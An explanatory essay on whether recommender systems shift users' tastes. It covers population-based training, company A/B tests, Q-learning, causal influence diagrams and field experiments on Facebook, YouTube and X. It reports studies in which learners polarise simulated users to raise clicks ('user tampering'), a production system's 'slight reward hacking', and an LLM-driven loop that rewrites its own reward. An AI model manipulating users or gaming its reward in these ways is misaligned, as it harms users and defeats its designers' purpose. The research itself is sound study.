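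A more accurate recommender might cause more drift simply because it is more accurate, so Krueger and colleagues compared drift at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more drift than ordinary training above 60 per cent accuracy, but with less at low accuracy. They conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive that the outer loop reveals.

Every article shown in this environment raises interest in its topic, so drift takes place by construction. The experiment can show only that an outer loop increases the drift. The pattern also depended on the types of user being about equally common at the start and on the mix of users changing faster than their interests.

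The feed also gives weaker evidence than the unit tests that networks scored well by causing drift. Krueger and colleagues compare how much interests moved, but this does not show whether the outer loop would have kept the same networks if interests had stayed fixed. The outer loop copies the networks but not the users, so a network that did well because its own users had become predictable might then serve users who had not.

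Context swapping slowed learning without an outer loop and made no clear difference to drift with one. The researchers think the method is unsuitable for this environment because the copies diverge, so the best choice in one may be wrong in another.

The A and B example suggests another way swapping can fail. Suppose each user switches at random between the two policies at every showing. Everyone's taste for both items then grows, but the taste for B grows faster, and B's total catches up with A's after eleven showings instead of six. The benefit of having shown B goes to whichever policy shows B next, usually the one that created the taste, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it would go to whichever policy comes next.

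### How far company testing resembles the outer loop

Companies select among policies too. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019) reports that thirteen organisations, including Facebook, Google and Netflix, together tested more than 100,000 variants in a year. Most recommenders in use are close to one-step rankers, so any selection for long-run effects in them would have to come from tests like these.

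However, company tests only loosely resemble population-based training. A typical test compares the existing system with one new variant, which engineers wrote for some purpose. Population-based training repeatedly compares dozens or hundreds of learners without anyone looking at why they differ. Many company tests also don't involve ranking.

Test length is the largest difference. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) write in *Novelty and Primacy* that experiments typically last a few weeks or months. A taste that takes a year to form will not affect the result of a three-week test. A company that runs tests this short may always be running the equivalent of the worked example's five-showing test, which A wins.

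Short tests can also favour changes that users soon turn against. Sadeghi and colleagues at Microsoft describe a test on the msn.com home page that replaced a button for Outlook.com with one for the Mail app. Page clicks rose by 4.7 per cent and button clicks by 28 per cent, but the increase in button clicks shrank rapidly from day to day. The team believes that users clicked the button expecting Outlook.com, then clicked it again or tried the one beside it, and gradually learned to stop. The team ended the test early to avoid annoying people further. In another case, a fault that showed users a blank page greatly increased page views because people kept reloading it.

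*Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) recounts a similar case at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Poor results sharply increased searches per user in the short term, because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. A company choosing by that measure over a few weeks would have kept the worse search engine. Users' immediate response to the poor results would explain that choice, rather than a change in their tastes.

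Sadeghi and colleagues call an effect that fades as users adjust a novelty effect, and one that grows a primacy effect. Item B is an extreme case of the second. They recommend routinely checking for both effects and running the test for longer if either is found. This would improve decisions, as intended, but it would also lengthen the period over which changes in users count towards the result, and B wins because of those changes.

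Some companies keep a holdout group of users who, for a long time, see none of the changes being tested. Collis says in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook has such a group to measure the combined longer-term effect of many changes. If tests had built up a taste in other users, comparing them with the holdout group could reveal it. But the comparison doesn't decide which policy is kept. That depends on whether staff see the result as a gain in engagement to extend or a change in people to undo.

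### Google's experiments on advertisements

The best-documented case of a company choosing policies by their slow effects on users comes from Google's search advertisements. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, studied how the advertisements people have already seen make them less inclined to click on advertisements ("ads blindness") or more inclined to ("ads sightedness"). These slow effects are small, which made them hard to measure. Over several months, a change in season or in another part of the system can shift a new policy's direct effect by more than the size of the slow effect.

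Their solution was to give both groups the same treatment for a period after the test. Any remaining difference between the groups must then come from what they saw during the test. In the worked example, the company would run A and B for ten showings and then show B to everyone. Users from the B group would click with a probability of 0.90 and users from the A group with a probability of 0.40. If tastes did not change, both groups would click with a probability of 0.40. The design therefore measures the accumulated change in users separately from the direct appeal of the item.

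A second design gives results while the test is still running. One group receives the new treatment throughout. For comparison, the system draws a new random sample each day from a large pool of browsers that almost always receive the old treatment, and gives that sample the new treatment for the day. Both groups receive the new treatment that day, but only the first has a history with it. Reassigning users this way resembles context swapping, except that Google does it to measure the effect of history rather than to stop a learner from exploiting that effect.

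*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes studies that usually lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, and a single learning rate fitted the curves reasonably well. The paper reports that seeing or clicking on good advertisements led people to click more, while bad ones led them to click less. Quality covered both an advertisement's relevance and the page it linked to.

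In response to these results, Google changed the auction that decides which advertisements appear in 2011, so that the ranking took account of an advertisement's long-run effect on users. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues remark that short A/B tests might support the idea that more advertisements bring in more money, but that their research shows that this idea is misguided over the long run.

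Here, a change in users explains the choice between policies. If users' willingness to click had been fixed, the argument for showing fewer advertisements would have been much weaker. But this case differs from the simple A/B test of A against B in two ways. First, the staff suspected the effect, measured it and built a model that predicts it from short-run figures, so they could predict it even though the rankers could not. Second, it is uncertain how far the effect counts as drift. Someone who stops clicking on advertisements after a run of bad ones may want the same things as before and simply have learned that advertisements rarely offer them.

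Sadeghi and colleagues say that companies usually reserve Google's type of design for a few experiments in which the team already suspects that users will adapt. This limits how often blind selection is combined with careful measurement. Staff may run a long test when they foresee a slow effect, but otherwise the test is usually short and the effect has little time to influence the result.

### Newer cases

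Meta's analytics team got a similar result when it tested sending some Facebook users only a few notifications (team's account quoted in *Analytics at Meta*, 2023). These users used the site less at first. The team suspected that more satisfied users would eventually use it more, so it kept the test going for a year. By the end, the group with fewer notifications was using Facebook more than the other group. A test of a few weeks would have favoured sending more notifications. As at Google, the long test favoured the less intrusive policy, so selecting policies for the slow changes they cause in users need not work against those users.

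Reducing advertising may bring a smaller gain on Facebook. Stalinski (2026) ran a field experiment in which 1,810 users installed a browser extension. Hiding 82 per cent of advertisements raised the time people spent on the platform by only 6 per cent. This is compatible with Google's result, which measured the inclination to click rather than time on the site. The Facebook result suggests that selecting for time on the platform would only weakly favour reducing advertising.

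Some effects disappear when a test ends. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) followed users of the music service Spotify after an experiment with personalised podcast recommendations. Large differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some vanished. The recommendations had changed what people played while the podcast shelf was on screen, but there was little sign of a lasting change in what people looked for. However, Spotify briefly removed the shelf after the experiment and later changed how prominently it appeared, which makes the later months harder to interpret. If tastes return to their starting point this easily, longer tests would give B no advantage.

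Researchers are still developing methods for estimating long-run effects. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of users adapting during a test, more than ten years after Google's paper addressed it.

### Automated outer loops

Engineers have begun to automate the choice of what to test, which brings company practice closer to population-based training. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that YouTube has used on several recommendation surfaces. Its two parts are both built on Google's Gemini language models. The first proposes changes to the ranking model, writes the code and scores each candidate on past data. The second selects once a day which candidates to put into live A/B tests and which tests to stop. Both read a shared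 journal of earlier attempts and their results. Human engineers supply the first idea and review the final figures.

The system runs roughly 100 experiments a week, while human engineers run between one and ten. It can also rewrite the reward, the formula that defines a good outcome for the ranking model. In one case it tuned four numbers in the reward using only the results of live tests. Within two weeks it found a combination that raised one measure for YouTube as a whole by 0.05 per cent and another for the particular surface by 0.21 per cent. Engineers had spent several months looking for settings that improved both and had not found any.

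That case is close to the outer loop of the unit tests because many candidates are compared repeatedly, with live results as the only guide. But two weeks leave little time for tastes to change, and Wang and colleagues report gains in business measures, not changes in what users want, so their results don't show whether drift contributed. The proposals also come from a language model that gives a reason for each change, whereas population-based training varies its learners at random. In principle, such a model could propose a change based on a prediction of how people will respond over time, which would add some planning to the process.

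Other groups are building similar systems. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three besides YouTube's, and warns that a language model left to choose its own direction wastes many costly and noisy trials. *CORAL* (2026) places a language model in a continuous loop that adjusts a working recommender's controls, measures the effect and records it for the next decision, under human supervision. Such a loop has no fixed test window, so how much slow change in users it can reward depends on how long it waits before evaluating each decision. Google's method of giving both groups the same treatment after a test could show how much of the advantage of the policies such a loop selects came from changing users.

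## What learning from long-run reward adds

An A/B test credits a policy with later clicks only after the whole policy has run for weeks. In reinforcement learning on long-run reward, the learner itself assigns that credit by including later clicks in the value of each recommendation. It can then favor a recommendation because it changes the user, even without predicting what the user will come to like.

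### How later clicks reach an early recommendation

Training of this kind raises a weighted sum of rewards:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

The weight γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate response counts and the learner is a one-step ranker. At 0.9, a click ten showings from now counts for about a third as much as a click now. At 0.99, a click 69 showings from now counts for about half as much.

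The table applies this to the feed with items A and B. It gives the discounted clicks from showing only one item indefinitely, first with changing tastes and then with tastes frozen at their starting values.

| Discount factor | A, tastes change | B, tastes change | A, tastes frozen | B, tastes frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 5.59 | 6.93 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
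| 0.99 | 59.47 | 87.33 | 50.00 | 40.00 |

B scores higher than A once the discount factor passes about 0.72. If the user's tastes are held fixed, A scores higher at every discount factor. So if a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 finds the best policy, it shows B because B changes the user's tastes, and the drift is a means to a higher score.

*Q-learning* is a standard way to find such a policy. The learner keeps a number, the Q-value, for every pair of a situation and an item. It estimates the discounted total that follows from showing the item in that situation and the best-rated items from then on. After each showing, the learner adjusts the number:

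new value = old value + *a* × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation − old value)

Apart from the term with γ, this is the one-step update from the first worked example. With that term, the value of a later situation counts toward the value of the recommendation that led to it.

Suppose the situation is the number of times the feed has shown B, and γ is 0.9. After ten showings, B's click chance stays at 0.90, so its value there settles at 9.0. The tenth showing has a click chance of 0.85 and leads to a situation worth 9.0, so its value moves towards 0.85 + 0.9 × 9.0, or 8.95. The ninth showing's value moves towards about 8.86. Repeating this step back to the first showing gives B a value of 6.93. Showing A first and then switching to B is worth 0.50 + 0.9 × 6.93, or 6.74. B therefore has the higher value at the start, although A is more likely to get a click then.

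Each update passes credit back by one showing, so credit reaches the first showing only after many rounds of training. The records must also cover every step in between, but they can come from different people. One user may have seen B four times and another may have reached the eighth showing through a promotion, and the learner can combine their records. An A/B test, by contrast, has to run "show B" in full on the same users. If hardly any user has seen B more than twice, the high values of later showings never reach the first one, and the learner keeps showing A.

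### Favouring a change without predicting it

The values in this table are amounts of discounted clicks, and none of them describes the user. B's starting value of 6.93 would be the same if showing B led to the same clicks for a reason unrelated to taste. A planner would calculate that figure by predicting how much the user will like B after each showing and adding up the resulting clicks, whereas the Q-learner stores only the total.

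Unlike the one-step ranker, the Q-learner shows B to users who don't yet prefer it, because similar users later clicked more. This choice depends on B changing users' tastes. If B stopped doing so, later rewards would fall, the learner would lower its estimate of B's value, and with further training it would return to A. This makes long-run reward learning a middle case between reacting and planning. The learner's own update reinforces the behavior, as copying does in population-based training.

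### Diagrams of control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) showed in *Agent Incentives* that incentives of this kind can be identified from a diagram of the problem before anyone trains a learner. A *causal influence diagram* has one node for the decision, one or more for the reward, and others for the other relevant variables. An arrow means that one thing affects another, and an arrow into the decision marks information available when the system chooses.

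In their recommender example, the decision is which posts to show and the reward is the number of clicks. One arrow runs from posts to clicks. A second path runs from posts to the user's influenced opinions and then to clicks. The user's original opinions are a separate node, and no arrow runs to it from the decision.

Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if it could alter its reward by choosing its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. The influenced opinions lie on such a path, but the original opinions do not. If people's opinions had no effect on clicks, there would be no such incentive, even if posts changed those opinions a lot as a side effect.

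In the A and B example, there is a control incentive on tastes both when drift is a means and when it is a by-product. Over 20 showings, the best policy is to show only B, which brings 15.25 clicks. If the user still saw B but had the tastes that showing A would have produced, B's click chance would stay at 0.40 and the total would fall to 8.00, so there is a control incentive. Drift is a means here because B wins only if tastes change. Over five showings, the best policy is A, with 2.60 clicks. Giving the user the tastes that B would have produced lowers this to 2.50, so there is a control incentive here too. But the drift is a by-product, because A would still be the best policy if tastes were frozen.

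A control incentive is therefore a weaker condition than drift being a means. If a system has one, changing the user adds to its reward, but that gain may not determine what the system does. Everitt and colleagues mention an older definition of intention that covers only the variables that determine the best policy's behaviour. That definition is closer to drift being a means, but they consider it not fully worked out.

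The diagram also leaves out quantities. A path shows that an incentive is possible for some set of numbers, but not how strong it is. The definition also concerns the best policies rather than the one a particular learner ends up with. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which is part of the work on removing such incentives in training, accordingly uses quotation marks when it describes them as what an agent "wants" to influence.

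### Kasirzadeh and Evans's political feed

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) extends the diagram to a series of recommendations. Each step has a record of the user's recent behaviour, a recommendation that depends on that record, and a reward. The paper also adds a node for interests that the record does not capture.

They justify the extra node with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The next click must therefore depend partly on something outside the records, here the user's interests, and what people read may change those interests. This creates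 a path from a recommendation to the user's later interests, then to the later record of clicks, and then to a later reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for behaviour that exploits this path. They count a system as exploiting it if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect later preferences. This definition is close to the frozen-taste test, but it also covers mere reaction, such as the one-step ranker that stays with B after three chance showings.

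They distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that calculates its reward. A recommender that changes its users leaves that function alone. Each click still counts as one click, but the system gets more clicks. In this respect, the recommender resembles the machine in the smile example.

Their simulation gives a learner 30 recommendations per user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A click earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.999, so the last click counts almost as much as the first. The learner's record consists of six numbers, namely how many items from each source it has shown and how many of those the user clicked. Five types of user start with these click chances:

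| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, their chance of clicking left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the chance can't rise above 0.75. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists don't change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing political views can make people more polarised.

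Under this rule, showing people things they dislike can increase total clicks. Suppose the factor were always 1.1. Seven right-wing items would then raise a strong left user's probability of clicking a left-wing item from 0.40 to the limit of 0.75. On average, those seven items would bring 0.7 clicks and the next 23 items, all left-wing, would bring 17.25, for a total of about 18. Showing 30 left-wing items from the start would bring an average of 12.

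The learner found this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the 30 steps showing centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's type. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these users were unlikely to click on them, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the opposite with right-wing users. The pattern held over 10,000 test runs per user type and also appeared with four user types that were not in the training population.

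Nothing the learner shows centrists alters their tastes, and with them it kept to items they already liked. That makes it hard to explain the right-wing items in the second quarter as information gathering, and suggests that the learner showed those items because of their effect on the user. The drift here is a means to long-run reward, although the learner has only six counts and a table of values to work with.

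Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned strategy with a crude policy that recommends at random for the first ten steps and then sticks with the source that has done best. The two collected similar total rewards. The crude policy may have polarised some users by chance, since about a third of its random items come from the opposing side. Kasirzadeh and Evans think the result makes the learner's behaviour more worrying, because repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy when a less manipulative one would have done about as well. The result also means that polarising users brought only a modest advantage, even in an environment designed to make polarisation possible. They acknowledge that their model of polarisation is greatly simplified.

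### Long-run and one-step training compared

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained both kinds of learner with the same code, changing only the discount factor, which was 0.99 for the long-run learner and 0 for the one-step learner. The environment includes a version of the claim by Stuart Russell, a co-author, that predictable users are worth more.

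Tastes and items in this environment are directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when an item points the same way as the user's taste, 0 when it is at a right angle, and −1 when it points the opposite way. Users start at around 130 degrees. They choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80 degrees, and even more so near 270, which makes engagement higher there. The researchers deliberately built in these two attractor points. Users' tastes also move towards whatever the users expect to find rewarding, given what the feed has been showing them.

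Besides engagement, Carroll and colleagues calculated how much users would have valued the same items if they had kept their initial tastes. They then repeated the calculation with the tastes users would have developed with a random feed, which they treat as a rough stand-in for natural change. Their combined measure is the sum of all three values, apart from small rounding differences.

| Policy | Engagement | Valued by initial tastes | Valued by random-feed tastes | Combined |
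|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-run training raised engagement by 31 per cent, but its recommendations scored almost exactly zero when judged by users' initial tastes. It moved users away from those tastes and gathered them in one region of the circle, while a random feed left them more spread out and mostly moved them towards the other attractor. An item at 270 degrees suits a user who has moved there, but it would have scored −0.77 with the same user at 130 degrees.

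The one-step policy pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly, so drift alone is not a sign of long-run training. Long-run training added further movement and the extra engagement that came with it. Some of the extra engagement might also have come from testing users early to learn their tastes, which a long-run learner has reason to do. But the learners already received running estimates of those tastes, so there was less to find out. Those estimates also make this a poor test of whether a learner can exploit drift without information about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans's learner, with its six counts, is a better test.

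The penalised versions were trained to raise all three quantities equally, so it is unsurprising that the long-run learner's combined measure rose from 6.33 to 16.05. The accompanying drop in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, below even that of the ordinary one-step policy, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues point out that penalising all departures from a few trusted kinds of change can also prevent changes that users would welcome.

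A company can't observe its users' tastes directly, so the team also trained a neural network to predict them from simulated records of what users saw and chose. Long-run learners trained against this network scored 15.52 on the true combined measure with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network ranked them in the right order, but it was least reliable about the unpenalised one, which a company would most need to catch. It estimated that learner's score at 7.17, more than twice the true value.

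Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-run learner would act on its incentive to change people, and they did not test real users. Their result shows that such a learner can find a change that raises its long-run reward, if one exists. Other evidence would have to show whether real people's tastes can change in such ways and whether a feed can cause those changes.

### What large platforms run

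Large platforms were training systems on long-run reward by the end of the 2010s, but in limited roles. Facebook's Horizon software, from 2018, applied reinforcement learning to notifications. A YouTube system from 2019 learned from watch time, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that it was one of several systems that nominated videos. A separate model scored the combined list, so a video nominated for its later effects still needed a high enough score from that model to be shown.

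The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) gives the most detailed recent account of a working recommender. It comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose main feeds have about 400 million daily users. Kuaishou's older system works in stages. Models predict the chance of a click, a like, a comment and other responses to each video, and the system adds these predictions together using weights the company chose. This makes it a one-step ranker whose score combines many kinds of response. In mid-2025 it still handled about three-quarters of requests in the main feeds.

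OneRec, which handled the rest, is a generative recommender. It produces recommendations much as a language model produces words, instead of scoring a list of existing candidates in stages. Each video has a three-part code, and the system generates the parts one after another from the user's viewing history. It first learns to reproduce what users watched, and then is trained with reinforcement learning.

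That second step differs from the long-run training in the simulations because the reward for a video depends only on the predicted response to that video. For each user in a small sample, OneRec generates 512 videos, and another model predicts how well each would suit that user. The update then makes videos that score above the group's average more likely. Later rewards are not added, so the discount factor is effectively 0, and training does not reward a video for changing the user's tastes in ways that would raise later rewards. OneRec can still cause drift in the same way as any one-step ranker.

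Its developers found a different mismatch between score and purpose. One training variant raised the predicted rate of viewing by 5.6 per cent compared with another, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04 per cent. They attribute this to "slight reward hacking" caused by a poorly defined reward. The system had become better at getting high scores from the model that predicts users' responses. A recommender can therefore meet its stated criterion and miss its designers' purpose without changing anyone's tastes.

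Kuaishou considered longer-term behaviour when deciding whether to adopt OneRec. Its main A/B test lasted a week and included a seven-day measure of continued use, which rose by 0.05 per cent in one app and 0.08 per cent in the other. In a test this short, a recommender can benefit only from changes in users that appear within days.

Generative recommenders have since spread to other uses. *TAGR* (2026) describes one in Kuaishou's live-stream advertising, where a reward model estimates the engagement and commercial value of candidates. *RecoGEM* (2026) reports more than nine months of generative recommendation across search, advertising and recommendations, in applications with an average of 400 million daily users. A recommender can train on immediate or long-run reward whether it generates items or ranks them.

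Some companies train on later reward, usually over short periods. *RecoMind* (2025) optimises satisfaction within a single session, and it increased engagement in a live test on a video streaming platform. It starts from an existing one-step model, partly because replacing such models with reinforcement learning is, according to the paper, "costly, risky, and resource-intensive". A learner whose rewards stop at the end of the session can exploit a mood or a passing interest, but it is not rewarded for a taste that takes months to form.

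*Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that recommenders are often optimised for short-term success, and describes a method that also considers long-term habits. One model predicts the chance that a user will briefly try a podcast, album or playlist. A second, the "stickiness" model, predicts how strong the user's listening habit with that item will become, and the final score combines the two. The method is based on the hypothesis that recommendations help to form lasting habits. Unlike the Q-learner, this system explicitly predicts the user's later behaviour and ranks items partly by that prediction. A new habit need not involve drift, since the user may simply have discovered a good podcast. But if a recommendation creates the taste behind the habit, the score rewards it for doing so.

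## What has been measured on real platforms

Simulated users change in whatever way their designers specify, so only experiments with real people can show whether a feed changes anyone's tastes. Stuart Russell's account of content-selection algorithms combines three claims:

- Ranking changes what users want.
- The change makes users easier to satisfy, which raises the score.
- Training, or the company, kept the ranking policy because of that change.

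To test whether ranking changes what users want, researchers would randomly assign people to different rankings and later compare what they choose from the same items. Random assignment matters because people with extreme views tend to seek out extreme content. To test whether the change in users raises the ranker's score, researchers would move both groups to the same new feed and see which group clicks more. The new feed's ranker should start with no data on either group, because a ranker with months of data on someone can serve that person better even if their tastes haven't changed. Neither experiment would show why a platform uses a particular ranking policy. Researchers would also need to know whether training or the company's tests would have picked the same policy if users' tastes had stayed the same.

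### Political attitudes on Facebook, YouTube and X

The best-known field experiments on feeds measure political attitudes rather than tastes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 23,377 adult users in the United States. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, Facebook showed treated users less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning by ranking it lower in their feeds. Such content made up 36 per cent of what they saw, against 54 per cent in the control group. Surveys found no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude, including ideological extremity and affective polarization (hostility towards the opposing party). The data rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population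 to about the 55th percentile.

In another experiment from the same election, Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. They measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the start and found no significant effect on affective polarization. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that such a comparison leaves out indirect effects. If ranking has changed what people choose to post, users of both feeds see the changed posts.

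The main YouTube experiments were much shorter. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a site that resembles YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people in total. In three of them, participants took a survey and came back a week later to watch a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more videos, each from a set of four. For some people, three of the four options took the same side as the last video, and for others only two did. In the fourth experiment, people watched fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or did not. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

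The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but hardly changed their attitudes. The first video had some effect on people with moderate views, so the surveys could detect at least some persuasion. However, in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier paper on three of the experiments, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that there are practical limits to how small an effect academic experiments can detect.

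Two experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then spent seven days moving these posts down for one group and adding more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study.

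On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their controls, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large. The results later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025).

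That experiment tested a ranking that the researchers had designed, whereas Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 US users to stay for about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, which they assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study switching the algorithm on separately from switching it off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

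| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Among users who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who moved to the algorithmic feed followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed. People keep following these accounts after they leave the algorithmic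 feed, so they still see their posts. This could explain why Guess and colleagues, who tested only switching the algorithm off, found no effect on Facebook and Instagram. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways Gauthier and colleagues did not measure.

Following an account could reflect a new taste or just the discovery of an account the person would always have liked. When Freitas-Groff drew this distinction in the forum thread, one commenter replied that preferences and information were hard to separate, and asked which of the two explained the division over abortion. This is a fair objection for political opinions, but the difference is easier to test for tastes, because researchers can tell everyone about the same accounts or videos and then see what they choose.

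### Why null results leave room for slow drift

The results from Facebook and X conflict less than they appear to. The effects on political attitudes at X were between 0.08 and 0.12 standard deviations, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 or more. They could therefore have missed an effect on Facebook as large as most of those at X, although the two experiments measured different attitudes and changed the feed in different ways.

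Slow drift is especially easy to miss. Suppose a user watches one clip a day on some subject, and each clip closes 0.2 per cent of the remaining gap between the user's taste and the clips. Five clips, as many as a participant watched in the YouTube experiments, would close 1 per cent of the original gap. Three months of clips would close 16 per cent, and two years would close 77 per cent. If the gap were half a standard deviation at the start, the user's taste would have moved by 0.08 standard deviations after three months and 0.38 after two years. The three-month shift is too small for the Facebook experiment to have ruled out, but the two-year shift is about three times the smallest it could rule out.

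Experiments also recruit people who already use the platform. After several years, a user's taste may have moved almost all the way towards the feed, so showing them more of the same would have little effect. Showing them less would not quickly undo the change either. If the taste returned at the same rate as it formed, only 16 per cent of the change would be reversed after three months. New users' tastes may be changing fastest, and we can learn little about them from experiments on established users.

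None of this is evidence that slow drift occurs. The null results limit how fast any drift can be, and effects can fade as well as accumulate. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 0 to 100 scale while using the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. The researchers measured warmth towards the other party only up to the day after the study, so nobody knows how long that change lasted.

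Ranking can therefore shift political opinions and feelings by small amounts within weeks, at least on X. The evidence that it changes what people want to see is weaker. Someone can feel colder towards the other party without wanting more hostile posts, and none of these experiments offered both groups the same choice of posts afterwards. Spotify's podcast experiment came closer to testing this, because its researchers followed listeners after the recommendations stopped. They found little lasting change.

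### Whether changed users are easier to satisfy

Freitas-Groff mainly doubted that the algorithm would benefit much from making people more predictable. He expected any such gain to be lost among random variation and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. A feed would have to show someone many videos to change them, and he thought the clicks on those videos would affect the score far more than any later change in behaviour. Whether this holds depends on how much tastes can grow. In the two-item example, the later gain far exceeds the early loss only because the user comes to like B so much.

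He also proposed an experiment in which one group would use a recommender and the other would not. Both would then enter the same environment, where researchers would test whether the first group had become more predictable. He suspected that the experiment would find no effect and noted that it could not distinguish new tastes from new information.

The experiments on X and Facebook measured engagement only while the groups still had different feeds. On X, turning on the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted opinions in a conservative direction. The algorithmic feed also showed posts with nearly five times as many likes on average, which could explain the extra engagement without any change in the users. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, including likes and reposts. People with more hostile posts in their feeds liked 5.5 per cent of posts, compared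 with 4.5 per cent in the control group. So a feed can make people feel colder towards their opponents without clearly increasing the usual measures of engagement.

When Facebook showed some users less like-minded content for three months, they became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they did see. If their taste for this content had weakened, the rate might have been expected to fall. But the increase is weak evidence about whether tastes changed, because Facebook had moved like-minded posts down the feed. The ones that still appeared were probably those with the highest scores, so users may have engaged more because the posts were better.

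### How a feed can change when the user has not

Recommenders also learn about their users, which is a further difficulty. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022 the platform ran a week-long campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of its users, it added a bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once one of the videos appeared in a user's feed, so each user was shown at most one video because of the bonus. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 controls.

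The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by about 15 per cent and total use by about 2 per cent. Total use stayed slightly higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher after eight weeks, even though the bonus had ended.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. It had little chance to correct this, because users can't click on items they never see. The campaign showed users this content, they watched it, and the recommender used their responses to adjust what it showed them later.

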